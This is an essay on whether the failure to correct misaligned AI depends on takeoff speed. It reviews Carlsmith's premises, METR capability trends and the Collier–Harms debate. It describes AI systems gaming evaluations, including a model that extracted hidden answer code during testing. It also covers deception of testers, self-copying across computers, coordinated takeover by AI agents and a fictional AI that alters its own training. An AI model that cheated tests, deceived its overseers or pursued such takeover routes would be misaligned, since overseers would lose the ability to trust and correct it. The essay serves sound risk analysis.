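# Does the failure to correct misaligned AI depend on takeoff speed?

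## What does it mean to say that misaligned AI will not be corrected?

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its designers and users did not intend. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that sufficiently capable misaligned systems could overpower humanity, meaning that one or more AI systems would permanently take control of the future from nearly all humans. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership, and people have since restated it in many forms.

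Much of the dispute over misaligned AI is about whether such systems will exist and what goals they will have, but how people respond to them also matters. Engineers patch faulty software, regulators ground aircraft and companies recall products, so if an AI system began to gather money or computing power that nobody meant it to have, we would expect somebody to notice and stop it. Anyone who concludes that AI will overpower humanity has to hold that such efforts will not be enough. This claim, which often goes unstated, is the correction-failure premise. A common defence of it is that AI will improve too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes. Seeing where the premise fits in the full argument helps us judge whether it needs that defence.

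### Grace's three claims

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) reduced the argument for existential risk ("x-risk", the risk of losing humanity's long-term future) to three claims before looking for weaknesses in it. The first is that superhuman AI systems, meaning those somewhat more capable than the most capable human, will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are economically valuable, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. The second is that their goals will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write down human goals or instil them reliably, but it is easy to find goals that are profitable at first and harmful later, such as maximising a company's revenue and nothing else. The third is that if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because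 the systems would be capable of taking control of it.

That last step infers what will happen from what the systems could do. The third claim holds only if the people who would rather prevent that outcome fail to do so. Grace's comparison with corporations shows that the inference needs further support. She reruns the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, seek power, and can do things far beyond any individual. Yet most people do not think corporations will end humanity's control of its future, partly because other people and organised groups keep them more or less in check. Someone who accepts the argument for AI but rejects it for corporations needs to explain why those checks would stop working for AI.

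Grace describes a fast and a slow way the third claim could come true. In the first, superhuman AI rapidly destroys humanity using extraordinary skill at technology design and strategy, which it either already has or gains through a cycle of self-improvement. In the second, AI systems gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources, which they can get more easily than people can because they are more intelligent.

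The rapid and gradual routes correspond only loosely to fast and slow progress in AI. Grace allows that rapid destruction might need only a mind mildly beyond our own, if highly destructive ideas lie just out of human reach. In that case, destruction would be sudden even though AI progress had been ordinary. On the gradual route, she thinks time helps humanity. If advanced AI at first did only a small part of the world's thinking, and its share grew over several decades, people would have long experience of its attempts to grab power before it did most of the thinking. They could also intervene, for instance by subsidising human involvement in the economy or putting AI systems at a disadvantage there. So the gradual route depends more than the rapid one on the premise that correction fails, because people would have to go years without making adequate use of their opportunities.

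A later version of the argument makes part of this explicit. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in 2024, lists "Inaction" among its assumptions, meaning that humanity takes no further special action to reduce existential risk from superhuman AI. They explain that they assume this because they want to inform decisions about taking such action, not because they think it unlikely. This is a sensible way to argue for action, but it means their conclusion describes what would happen by default, which is weaker than a forecast. A forecast would have to assume that people make a special effort and it is not enough, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody makes one. Even the weaker assumption allows companies to correct AI systems for ordinary business reasons, since a company that switches off a system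 for misusing its credit card is not taking special action against existential risk.

### Carlsmith's premises and his definition of correction

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, divides the argument more finely. He sets out six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power over humans would do for them. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.
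2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems run into circumstances in which they do seek power in unintended ways, with a very large impact: say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
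5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability conditional on the ones before it. His argument improves on the three-claim version by separating AI systems seeking power, the fourth premise, from AI systems getting and keeping it, the fifth. No single system has to take control of the world. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, which are powerless relative to humans although no one human or institution rules the world.

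He uses "correction" to mean that people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. This looks easy in some cases, such as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It looks very hard in others, such as when a system has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself to each of them. Such a system might be difficult to eradicate even if everybody agreed that it should be.

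Carlsmith's definition of correction is narrower than the everyday one because it concerns power. Fixing a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice, for example, would not count. Correction also has two parts, noticing and preventing, and either can fail without the other. Both are easy in the Bitcoin case. In the case of the copied system, people have noticed, but prevention is difficult. Carlsmith mentions that destroying every copy might require an extreme step, such as shutting down the internet, and that people might be unwilling to take it. Humans might then end up sharing power with the system. He regards that outcome as dire and doubts that it would last, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

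Developers can shut down one misaligned system and still use the method that produced it. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to lead to wider responses, such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements, and changes in safety practice. Whether humanity corrects misaligned AI depends on these responses at least as much as on shutting down individual systems. He thinks corrective efforts "might well" avert catastrophe, but that nothing guarantees it.

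Carlsmith discusses correction under the fifth premise, but the fourth depends on it too. The first system to misbehave is unlikely to do a trillion dollars of damage. He thinks weaker systems would plausibly misbehave earlier, in places where people catch them, giving what he calls warning shots. If developers and governments responded well enough, by finding better training methods or by declining to deploy systems they could not trust, the later and larger damage would never occur and the fourth premise would be false. The fourth premise can therefore be true only if the warnings never come or the response to them falls short. Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that warnings would suffice, the first being that recognising a problem does not solve it. For the fifth premise to be true, people must also fail to contain the damage once it is under way and plain to see.

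Correcting these two failures takes different abilities. Acting on early warnings takes research, rules and restraint, which work over months and years. Containing a system that is already loose takes detection and quick reaction, perhaps within hours, and probably the help of other AI systems. Carlsmith stresses that the outcome of any bid for power depends on the opposition as well as the system's own ability, and that a world with APS systems would probably be far better at detecting and resisting them than the world of 2021. So rapid progress could leave no time to study the warnings, but the eventual power grab might still be clumsy enough to stop.

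The two failures are also not independent. If the fourth premise has come true, humanity has already shown either that it is bad at correcting misaligned AI or that the problem is hard, and both make the fifth more likely. But a trillion-dollar disaster might also provoke a response nobody would have contemplated before. Carlsmith has in mind globally coordinated bans on certain automated systems, and points out that high-profile accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States.

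### What "takeoff" can mean

Writers usually discuss speed in terms of takeoff, the transition from a lower level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Carlsmith found that the literature mixes together five ideas about takeoff.

- A *fast* takeoff takes little calendar time.
- A *discontinuous* takeoff goes much faster than an extrapolation from past progress would have predicted.
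- A *concentrated* takeoff leaves one actor, possibly an AI system itself, with much more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
- In an *intelligence explosion*, AI contributes to AI research, which produces better AI, and for a while this loop makes capabilities grow explosively.
- In *recursive self-improvement*, one particular system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

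Any of these can occur without some of the others. Progress can be fast and still follow the earlier trend, if the trend was steep. It can be fast while several companies remain close competitors. It can also be fast without a feedback loop. If the world already had a large stock of computing hardware when somebody found the right program to run on it, that hardware alone could allow capabilities to jump. And a feedback loop can weaken and stop, so AI that helps to build better AI does not by itself guarantee an explosion.

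The differences matter a good deal for correction. The length of a takeoff affects how much people can get done during it, and discontinuity affects whether they see it coming. Concentration affects who is left to resist, because a system with nearly equal rivals faces opposition that a system far ahead of its rivals does not. The remaining two are possible causes of the other three. Carlsmith says that some people he has met think the danger requires some combination of the five. He disagrees, and his argument assumes none of them.

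Another distinction applies across his list: AI capabilities can grow inside a laboratory well before they change anything outside it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND whose prose was mostly drafted by language models and then checked by researchers, separates three stages: a capability exists, companies build it into products people use, and society measurably changes. The gaps between these stages vary widely. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains showed up across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The report treats diffusion, the spread of a capability through the economy, as a separate question from takeoff. Fast capability growth with slow diffusion worries some people most, because outsiders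 would see little of what was happening until a company decided to deploy. Until then, only the developer's own staff might be in a position to notice a fault.

Estimates of takeoff speed often measure different things. Bostrom timed the step from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which is intelligence far beyond the human level. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Both definitions measure capability, so Davidson counts a task that AI could automate even if no employer has automated it yet.

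Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measured takeoff speed by economic growth. In a 2018 essay he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and this became a standard definition of "slow takeoff". Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth, in four years at about 19 per cent, and in one year at 100 per cent. Christiano's definition allows the one-year doubling to follow immediately after the four-year doubling, so the world economy could take only about five years to go from growth that no large country has sustained to growth that nobody has ever seen. A period of that length is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano used "slow" to mean continuous, in the sense that intermediate systems come first and people use them.

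A continuous takeoff may bring powerful AI sooner. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if progress is smooth, today's AI is already helping to build tomorrow's, whereas a sudden jump later implies that AI contributed little to its own development until then. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* makes the same point by plotting both takeoffs on one chart, where the "slow" curve is higher throughout. The LessWrong essay proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but one of its commenters replies that smoothness does not determine how long a takeoff lasts either. For example, the first transformative AI might need a training run of 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> computing operations, and superintelligence one of 10<sup>34</sup>. Both could be a long way off and progress could be smooth, yet only a threefold increase in computing would separate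 them, which the commenter supposes might take a year.

Output can also be misleading in the other direction. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which the part driven by AI starts out tiny but grows much faster than the rest. Total output hardly changes until AI is about to reach the transformative level, and then it surges. A government that watched only the growth figures would see a sudden break, even though the technology developed step by step. Continuous development therefore helps people correct misaligned AI only if it produces intermediate systems they can observe and leaves enough time between them to act. A takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition without meeting both conditions.

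### Two questions about speed

Another commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests a measure more relevant to correction, the time between when senior people in government realize what is coming and when AI systems, acting together, could take over if they wanted to. That time depends not only on AI capabilities but also on who is in office and how well institutions could fight an AI system that had escaped control. A country could therefore make better use of a shorter takeoff than a longer one if its government realized sooner what was coming.

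Whether the failure of correction depends on takeoff speed is two questions. The first is whspeed is necessary for failure, or whether correction could fail even if people had years to watch intermediate systems misbehave. A single credible account of such a failure is enough to show that speed is not necessary. The second is how much speed raises the chance of failure. One account can't answer this, because it requires comparing the chance that correction fails in a fast takeoff with the chance that it fails in a gradual one, and estimating how likely each kind of takeoff is. Speed could be unnecessary for catastrophe and still account for most of the danger if, for example, correction would nearly always succeed given a decade and nearly always fail given a month.

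## Why would a fast takeoff leave no time for correction?

The argument that correction would fail in a very short takeoff is older than modern AI. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better than people at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom's fast takeoff, which is over within days, is a later version of the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the dangers of AI, supposed in a 2008 essay that once AI passed a critical point, self-improvement would carry it to superintelligence within weeks. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes all three as standard statements of the view before arguing against it.

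Correcting a misaligned AI takes time. Somebody has to notice a fault, find its cause, repair it and get the repair adopted, a process called a correction cycle. AI systems that help with AI research bring the next generation of systems sooner, and that generation helps more. If the correction cycle stays the same length while the gap between generations shrinks, a stronger system will eventually be in use before people finish repairing the previous one, and on Yudkowsky's timescale they would hardly have noticed the fault by then.

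A fix that comes too late for one system may still work on its successor. The argument therefore also depends on faults changing as systems become more capable. Carlsmith gives a reason to expect this for deception. Adults can easily spot children's lies, but that does not prepare them to spot the lies of adults much cleverer than themselves. Similarly, a test that exposed one system's deceptions might miss those of the next.

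The argument also assumes that people keep the system running while the fault remains, when they could switch it off. Carlsmith notes that a company can quickly decide to recall a product, even without knowing what went wrong. Speed is therefore a bigger obstacle to learning from a fault than to switching a system off. If takeoff takes hours, there may be no time for either. If it takes a few years, people could switch the system off, but having the time doesn't mean they would.

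Carlsmith adds two other effects of rapid progress. One is general upheaval. Officials who have to deal with a misbehaving AI system might also face mass lay-offs and a new kind of cyberattack that month, all caused by the same advances. The other is that a short lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. A developer three months ahead of its rivals has systems about 1.2 times as capable as theirs if capabilities double every year, but eight times as capable if they double every month. The gap matters because people would probably need other AI systems to help contain one that had escaped control, and those systems might be the ones three months behind.

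### Growth per correction cycle

If a measure of capability doubles every *D* months and a correction cycle takes *C* months, the measure grows by a factor of 2<sup>*C*/*D*</sup> in each cycle. The table assumes a six-month cycle for illustration, but real corrections vary widely in length.

| Capability doubles every | Growth during a six-month cycle | Cycle that would keep growth to 1.4 times |
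|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 2 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 2 weeks |

In the first row, by the time engineers have repaired a system, the current one is moderately better. In the last row, the system they studied has little in common with the one now running. To get back to the position in the first row, they would have to find each flaw, fix it and distribute the repair within two weeks.

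Danger probably depends less on these ratios than on whether a system can do particular things, such as copy itself out of a company's computers or deceive the people testing it. A system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. Growth of 1.4 times could bring one of those abilities within reach, while growth of 64 times on some other measure could bring none.

The cycle could also get shorter, because AI can help find faults and write repairs. If AI halved both the cycle and the doubling time, growth per cycle would stay the same. But AI will not speed up every part of the cycle equally. Suppose four of the six months are technical work and two are spent getting companies and regulators to adopt the repair. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster but doesn't shorten adoption, the cycle falls to 2.4 months. If AI also makes capability research ten times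 faster, a doubling time of 12 months falls to 1.2 months. Capability then grows fourfold in each cycle instead of 1.4 times, so people still fall behind even though they repair faults much faster than before.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in January that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown by a factor of about 2.6 every six months. The older set had given 165 days for the same models, or a factor of about 2.2 every six months. The trend became steeper because the changes to the tasks and testing software lowered the estimates for two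 versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

The revised set soon became too easy. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so it is a poor measure of models that can handle tasks of that length. In June, METR (2026) found a different problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The highest is about four and a half doublings above the lowest, equal to a year and a half of progress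 at one doubling every four months. Cheating also makes correction harder, because tests are one of the main ways people notice a system's faults.

METR's newest results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, come from a larger set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person a working week. At that rate, task length grows 3.2 times in six months and tenfold in a year. These figures support the warning in Sarma and colleagues' RAND report that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrived in the late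 2020s.

In the same update, METR found that the models were much weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but this works less well for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

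The result about evaluations is especially relevant to correction because designing a good test for a fault is part of noticing it. On this evidence, AI designs such tests badly while it is rapidly getting better at coding. For now, AI may speed up the growth of capabilities more than the correction of faults. One set of tasks from one organisation is not enough to establish this, and the gap could close.

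In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam doubts that METR's headline trend describes real work at all. He compares it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research is messier than benchmark tasks, and on his reading AI completes much shorter pieces of it. He also finds that the length of internal task OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. If he is right, growth per correction cycle on the tasks that matter most to AI research is smaller than METR's figures suggest. However, the clearest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, and his comparison uses little or no data from that company, which had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

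### Whether the loop speeds itself up

An explosion requires doubling times that keep shrinking, so AI must speed up AI research by more and more. A steady doubling time, even a short one, is not enough. Grace pointed out in 2022 that finding a feedback loop does not show that it is a fast one. Technology already helps to improve technology, and this has not caused an explosion. She also questioned another common argument for a sudden leap, that small differences between human and ape brains go with enormous differences in what the two species can do. Some of those differences may be in communication, which would make them weak evidence about machines. And even if there was one powerful cognitive trick, AI researchers would not necessarily discover it just as their systems reach human level.

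Models of a software intelligence explosion are attempts to predict when progress would be fast if AI took over the research that improves AI software while the stock of computer chips stayed the same. In these models, progress speeds up if the supply of research grows faster than its difficulty. Suppose each doubling in software quality also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do, but takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes four and a half and the third about three and a half, and an endless series of doublings would fit into two years, though in reality some physical limit would end it. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the intervals grow by half each time, from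 six months to nine and then more than thirteen, and progress keeps slowing.

This simple version assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use chips. Suppose that two of the first six months go on experiments that extra researchers could not shorten. Even if the thinking time shrinks to almost nothing, the interval never falls below two months. Progress would be very fast but not explosive, and growth in a six-month correction cycle would level off at just under eight times. Anyone who forecasts an explosion therefore has to assume that AI can find ways around the shortage of chips, perhaps by choosing experiments better or learning more from small ones. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion.

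The closest look at the loop in practice is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

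That estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but says this is very uncertain. Zvi's commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one step up, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace, though Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading.

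Even a true doubling of the pace would not show that the loop sustains itself. People still directed the research at Anthropic, and AI mostly assisted them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

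The productivity figures also suggest that something is slowing the loop. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet capabilities were improving only about twice as fast. The employees may have overestimated their own productivity, which is easy to do. AI may be speeding up work that does not set the pace of progress, so that people spend the time they save waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next. Or the newest model may not have been in use long enough to affect the scores, in which case more acceleration is on its way. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it.

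Grace's objection still holds against a takeoff of minutes or days, since nothing measured so far comes near that speed, but it is weaker against a takeoff of a few years. In 2022 she could describe a future in which AI helped AI research about as much as technology has usually helped technology. If METR's central estimate is right, AI's help has already gone well beyond that in a single year.

METR's work also shows how long the first part of a correction cycle can take. In a second document from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports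 that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration overall. The public learned of this on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, and no repair had yet begun. On the newest estimate, METR's time horizon doubles in about as long. Sarma and colleagues had recommended that laboratories track the automation of their own research in a form they could share, and had predicted that companies would be reluctant to do so alone.

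### From fast thinking to fast impact

Even an explosive loop would produce only better software. To overpower humanity, AI systems would have to turn it into power over the world, and that could take much longer. Luuk breaks the idea of a fast catastrophe into six conditions, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent system comes into existence.
2. It either already has the knowledge it needs to cause a catastrophe or lacks some of it.
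3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something that matters, such as critical infrastructure.
5. The knowledge and control together are enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. It misuses them quickly.

Luuk mainly disputes the third condition. A system that needs a new weapon or manufacturing technology has to run experiments to find out what works, and greater intelligence does not make the physical processes in those experiments run faster. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Grace makes a related point about the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even though John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of his century, worked on it.

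Luuk illustrates the point with a simulation in which an agent searches for useful discoveries among many worthless hypotheses. The agent's intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. It picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, with a chance *r* of finding a useful one, so its chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)*r*. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a useful one 91 per cent of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the time, so the first is 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but the first agent is never more than nine times as fast (0.9 divided by 0.1). Each test takes the same time whichever agent chose it. Tests took 100 times as long in the simulated physical world as in the digital one, and even an agent with β = 1 needed 902 units of time to make every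 discovery in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital world.

The ceiling of nine follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, which in this model only chooses between hypotheses. A real system might devise an experiment that settled several questions at once, or run thousands of experiments in parallel in automated laboratories. Luuk acknowledges that the model also leaves out how inventors combine earlier results into new ones. The simulation shows why slow tests would limit a very intelligent system, but it gives no reason to think the limit would be months instead of days.

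If the limit is months, it helps with only part of the problem. Much of AI research is digital, and Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital work, so AI could still improve faster than people could repair it. Slow experiments would give people time to contain a system that had already begun to seek power. If the system needed six months of laboratory work before it could do anything decisive, people would have one six-month correction cycle to find and close the laboratory, as long as they knew to look. If one of the six conditions fails, a slower catastrophe is still possible, because the conditions describe only the fast kind.

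Luuk names two routes that avoid the slow link. In one, people have already built something capable of catastrophe and protected it with a narrow barrier, such as a single authorisation, so the system has nothing to invent. In the other, everything the system needs is digital, like automated financial transfers and cloud computing accounts, which respond at machine speed to anyone with the right credentials. On either route the outcome depends on the fourth condition, and Luuk recommends requiring approval by several people, physical keys and compulsory delays for such actions. In the simulated digital world, these gates cut the advantage of the agent with β = 0.9 over the one with β = 0.1 from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. An agent that wastes little time on bad hypotheses loses proportionally more when it has to wait for permission. The gates work only while people keep them in place, and companies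 have a commercial reason to remove them because the gates delay work that AI is used to speed up.

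## Does the argument need a sudden jump, or only a point of no return?

The argument from speed depends on AI improving faster than people can fix its problems, so a slow enough takeoff would answer it. Another argument applies at any pace. If AI keeps improving, however smoothly, there will probably be a first occasion on which AI systems could take control from humanity if they tried. Until then, a mistake about what the systems are trying to do may waste money or even kill people, but humanity survives and can learn from it. After that, a mistake could be permanent. A decade of gradual progress would then lead to that occasion later than a month of explosive progress, but would still lead to it.

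### The first critical try

Yudkowsky calls this occasion the "first critical try". In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he accepted that weaker systems can teach us a great deal. But he thought that most of the danger comes from having to succeed the first time with a system strong enough to kill everyone. With unlimited retries, he thought, people would work out within a century which ideas were any good. The need to succeed the first time is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. They write that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test".

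Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) examines how much follows from this. Many critical tries are harmless. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water couldn't learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time. They landed on the moon by practising in safer settings that were similar enough to learn from. Having only one try is therefore alarming only if failure is reasonably likely, and Carlsmith thinks much of the worry is that safer settings can't teach us enough about AI.

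Carlsmith ties the critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Until AI systems have that ability, people can rely on them being too weak to take over, but afterwards safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes four forms of the advantage, and a single system holds it in only one of them.

| Form of advantage | What a takeover would require | How people might prevent the advantage |
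|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents try together | Rely less on AI agents for defence, and stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately within a short period | Harder, because stopping them from coordinating is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Several agents seek power separately over a long period | Easier, because people have time to deal with each one |

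Using AIs to prevent any one AI from taking over can make it possible for them to take over together. People might need a superintelligent AI doing cybersecurity to defend against a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an assistant they can't understand. Carlsmith sees some ways to avoid this, such as using defensive tools that aren't agents or denying the agents private channels of communication. But he thinks that if AI development continues unabated, some group of AI agents will probably be able to take over by coordinating.

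He also notes that there may be no sharp threshold, only a series of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last. Suppose three successive systems would succeed with probabilities of 5, 20 and 50 per cent. If all three try, humanity has a 38 per cent chance of surviving (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5). If people learn enough from the first attempt to prevent the other two, the chance is 95 per cent. If the first two systems never try, people learn nothing from them and have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the third. So the lack of a sharp threshold helps people only if the weaker systems make their attempts early and people learn from them.

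### The dispute between Collier and Harms

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier rejects the one-shot claim. She takes the risk from superintelligence seriously, but argues that the book depends on a fast takeoff and barely defends the idea that one will happen. She thinks people have only one shot if today's AI is so unlike superintelligence that studying it teaches them nothing, but will have more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast.

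Her evidence was that progress had been more gradual than Yudkowsky expected. He once predicted that AI would take almost no time to go from village idiot to Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time in between. Developers have used that time to fix problems. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage. By 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such overt hostility was extremely rare.

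Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. In the book's story of a takeover, the AI can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control, a choice Harms says was deliberate. He also disagrees with Collier about what counts as a shot. If a weak AI tries to take over and fails, people learn something useful, but they still have no experience with an AI that could succeed. He compares this to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. We already have spacecraft and relevant knowledge, but we would get only one attempt. Harms agrees that slower progress would help and wants policies to bring it about. He thinks work on current systems is relevant but unlikely to be enough.

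Collier responded in the comments, withdrawing her claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion. But she still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. Her example was Sable, the AI in the book's story. Its developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to alter its own training and begins to think in a way they can't read. She asked why the lessons from containing earlier models wouldn't help to contain Sable if it only does the same things more intensely.

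Another commenter thought the story was hardly more abrupt than real AI development. Sable combines three technical advances, and the commenter counted about as many between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including training on tool use and long chains of reasoning. If that is right, progress that looks smooth over five years can still include single steps big enough to defeat a particular safeguard, because developers release AI in generations. Developers can fix a fault between generations, as they did with Sydney's successors, but in that case the public had already encountered the fault.

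Collier's other objection was that the ability to take over depends on the world as well as on the AI, so there is no fixed level of intelligence at which it becomes possible. AI could surpass human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to overthrow humanity by itself, partly because tasks such as designing a biological weapon may need slow experiments. What happens during that period would depend on how people responded, with or without the help of other AI systems. A Lawfare review of the book similarly lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open.

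A third commenter doubted that there would be a single decisive system to get right. On this view, control would pass to AI as it might pass to genetically enhanced people, who would gradually take more of the senior jobs and the wealth without any first "superhuman" whose creation decided the outcome. Developers could release imperfect systems, watch them fail and improve the next ones. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI will take over alone. It doesn't rule out Carlsmith's other three forms of advantage, because many systems that each arrived gradually might still be able to take over together.

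Harms is right that smooth progress doesn't remove the point of no return. But such a point doesn't make failure certain, as Collier argues, and Harms conceded that the book doesn't prove that failure is certain. Collier said she would have accepted the claim that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. They still disagree about how much people will know by the time they reach that point of no return.

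### What the last safe system can teach

What people learn from the last system unable to take over might not apply to the first one that could, even if progress is so smooth that the two are almost identical. Such smooth progress looks like the best case for Collier, because lessons should carry over between such similar systems. Yudkowsky explains why they might not in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because even if they are no cleverer the second time, they can tell when the money is worth stealing.

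If Collier is right that the ability to take over depends on the state of the world, an existing system could cross a threshold without any change in its capabilities. A company could give it control of more computers, or an army could connect it to more weapons. It would then have an opportunity to take over, and nobody would have tested how it behaves when it has one.

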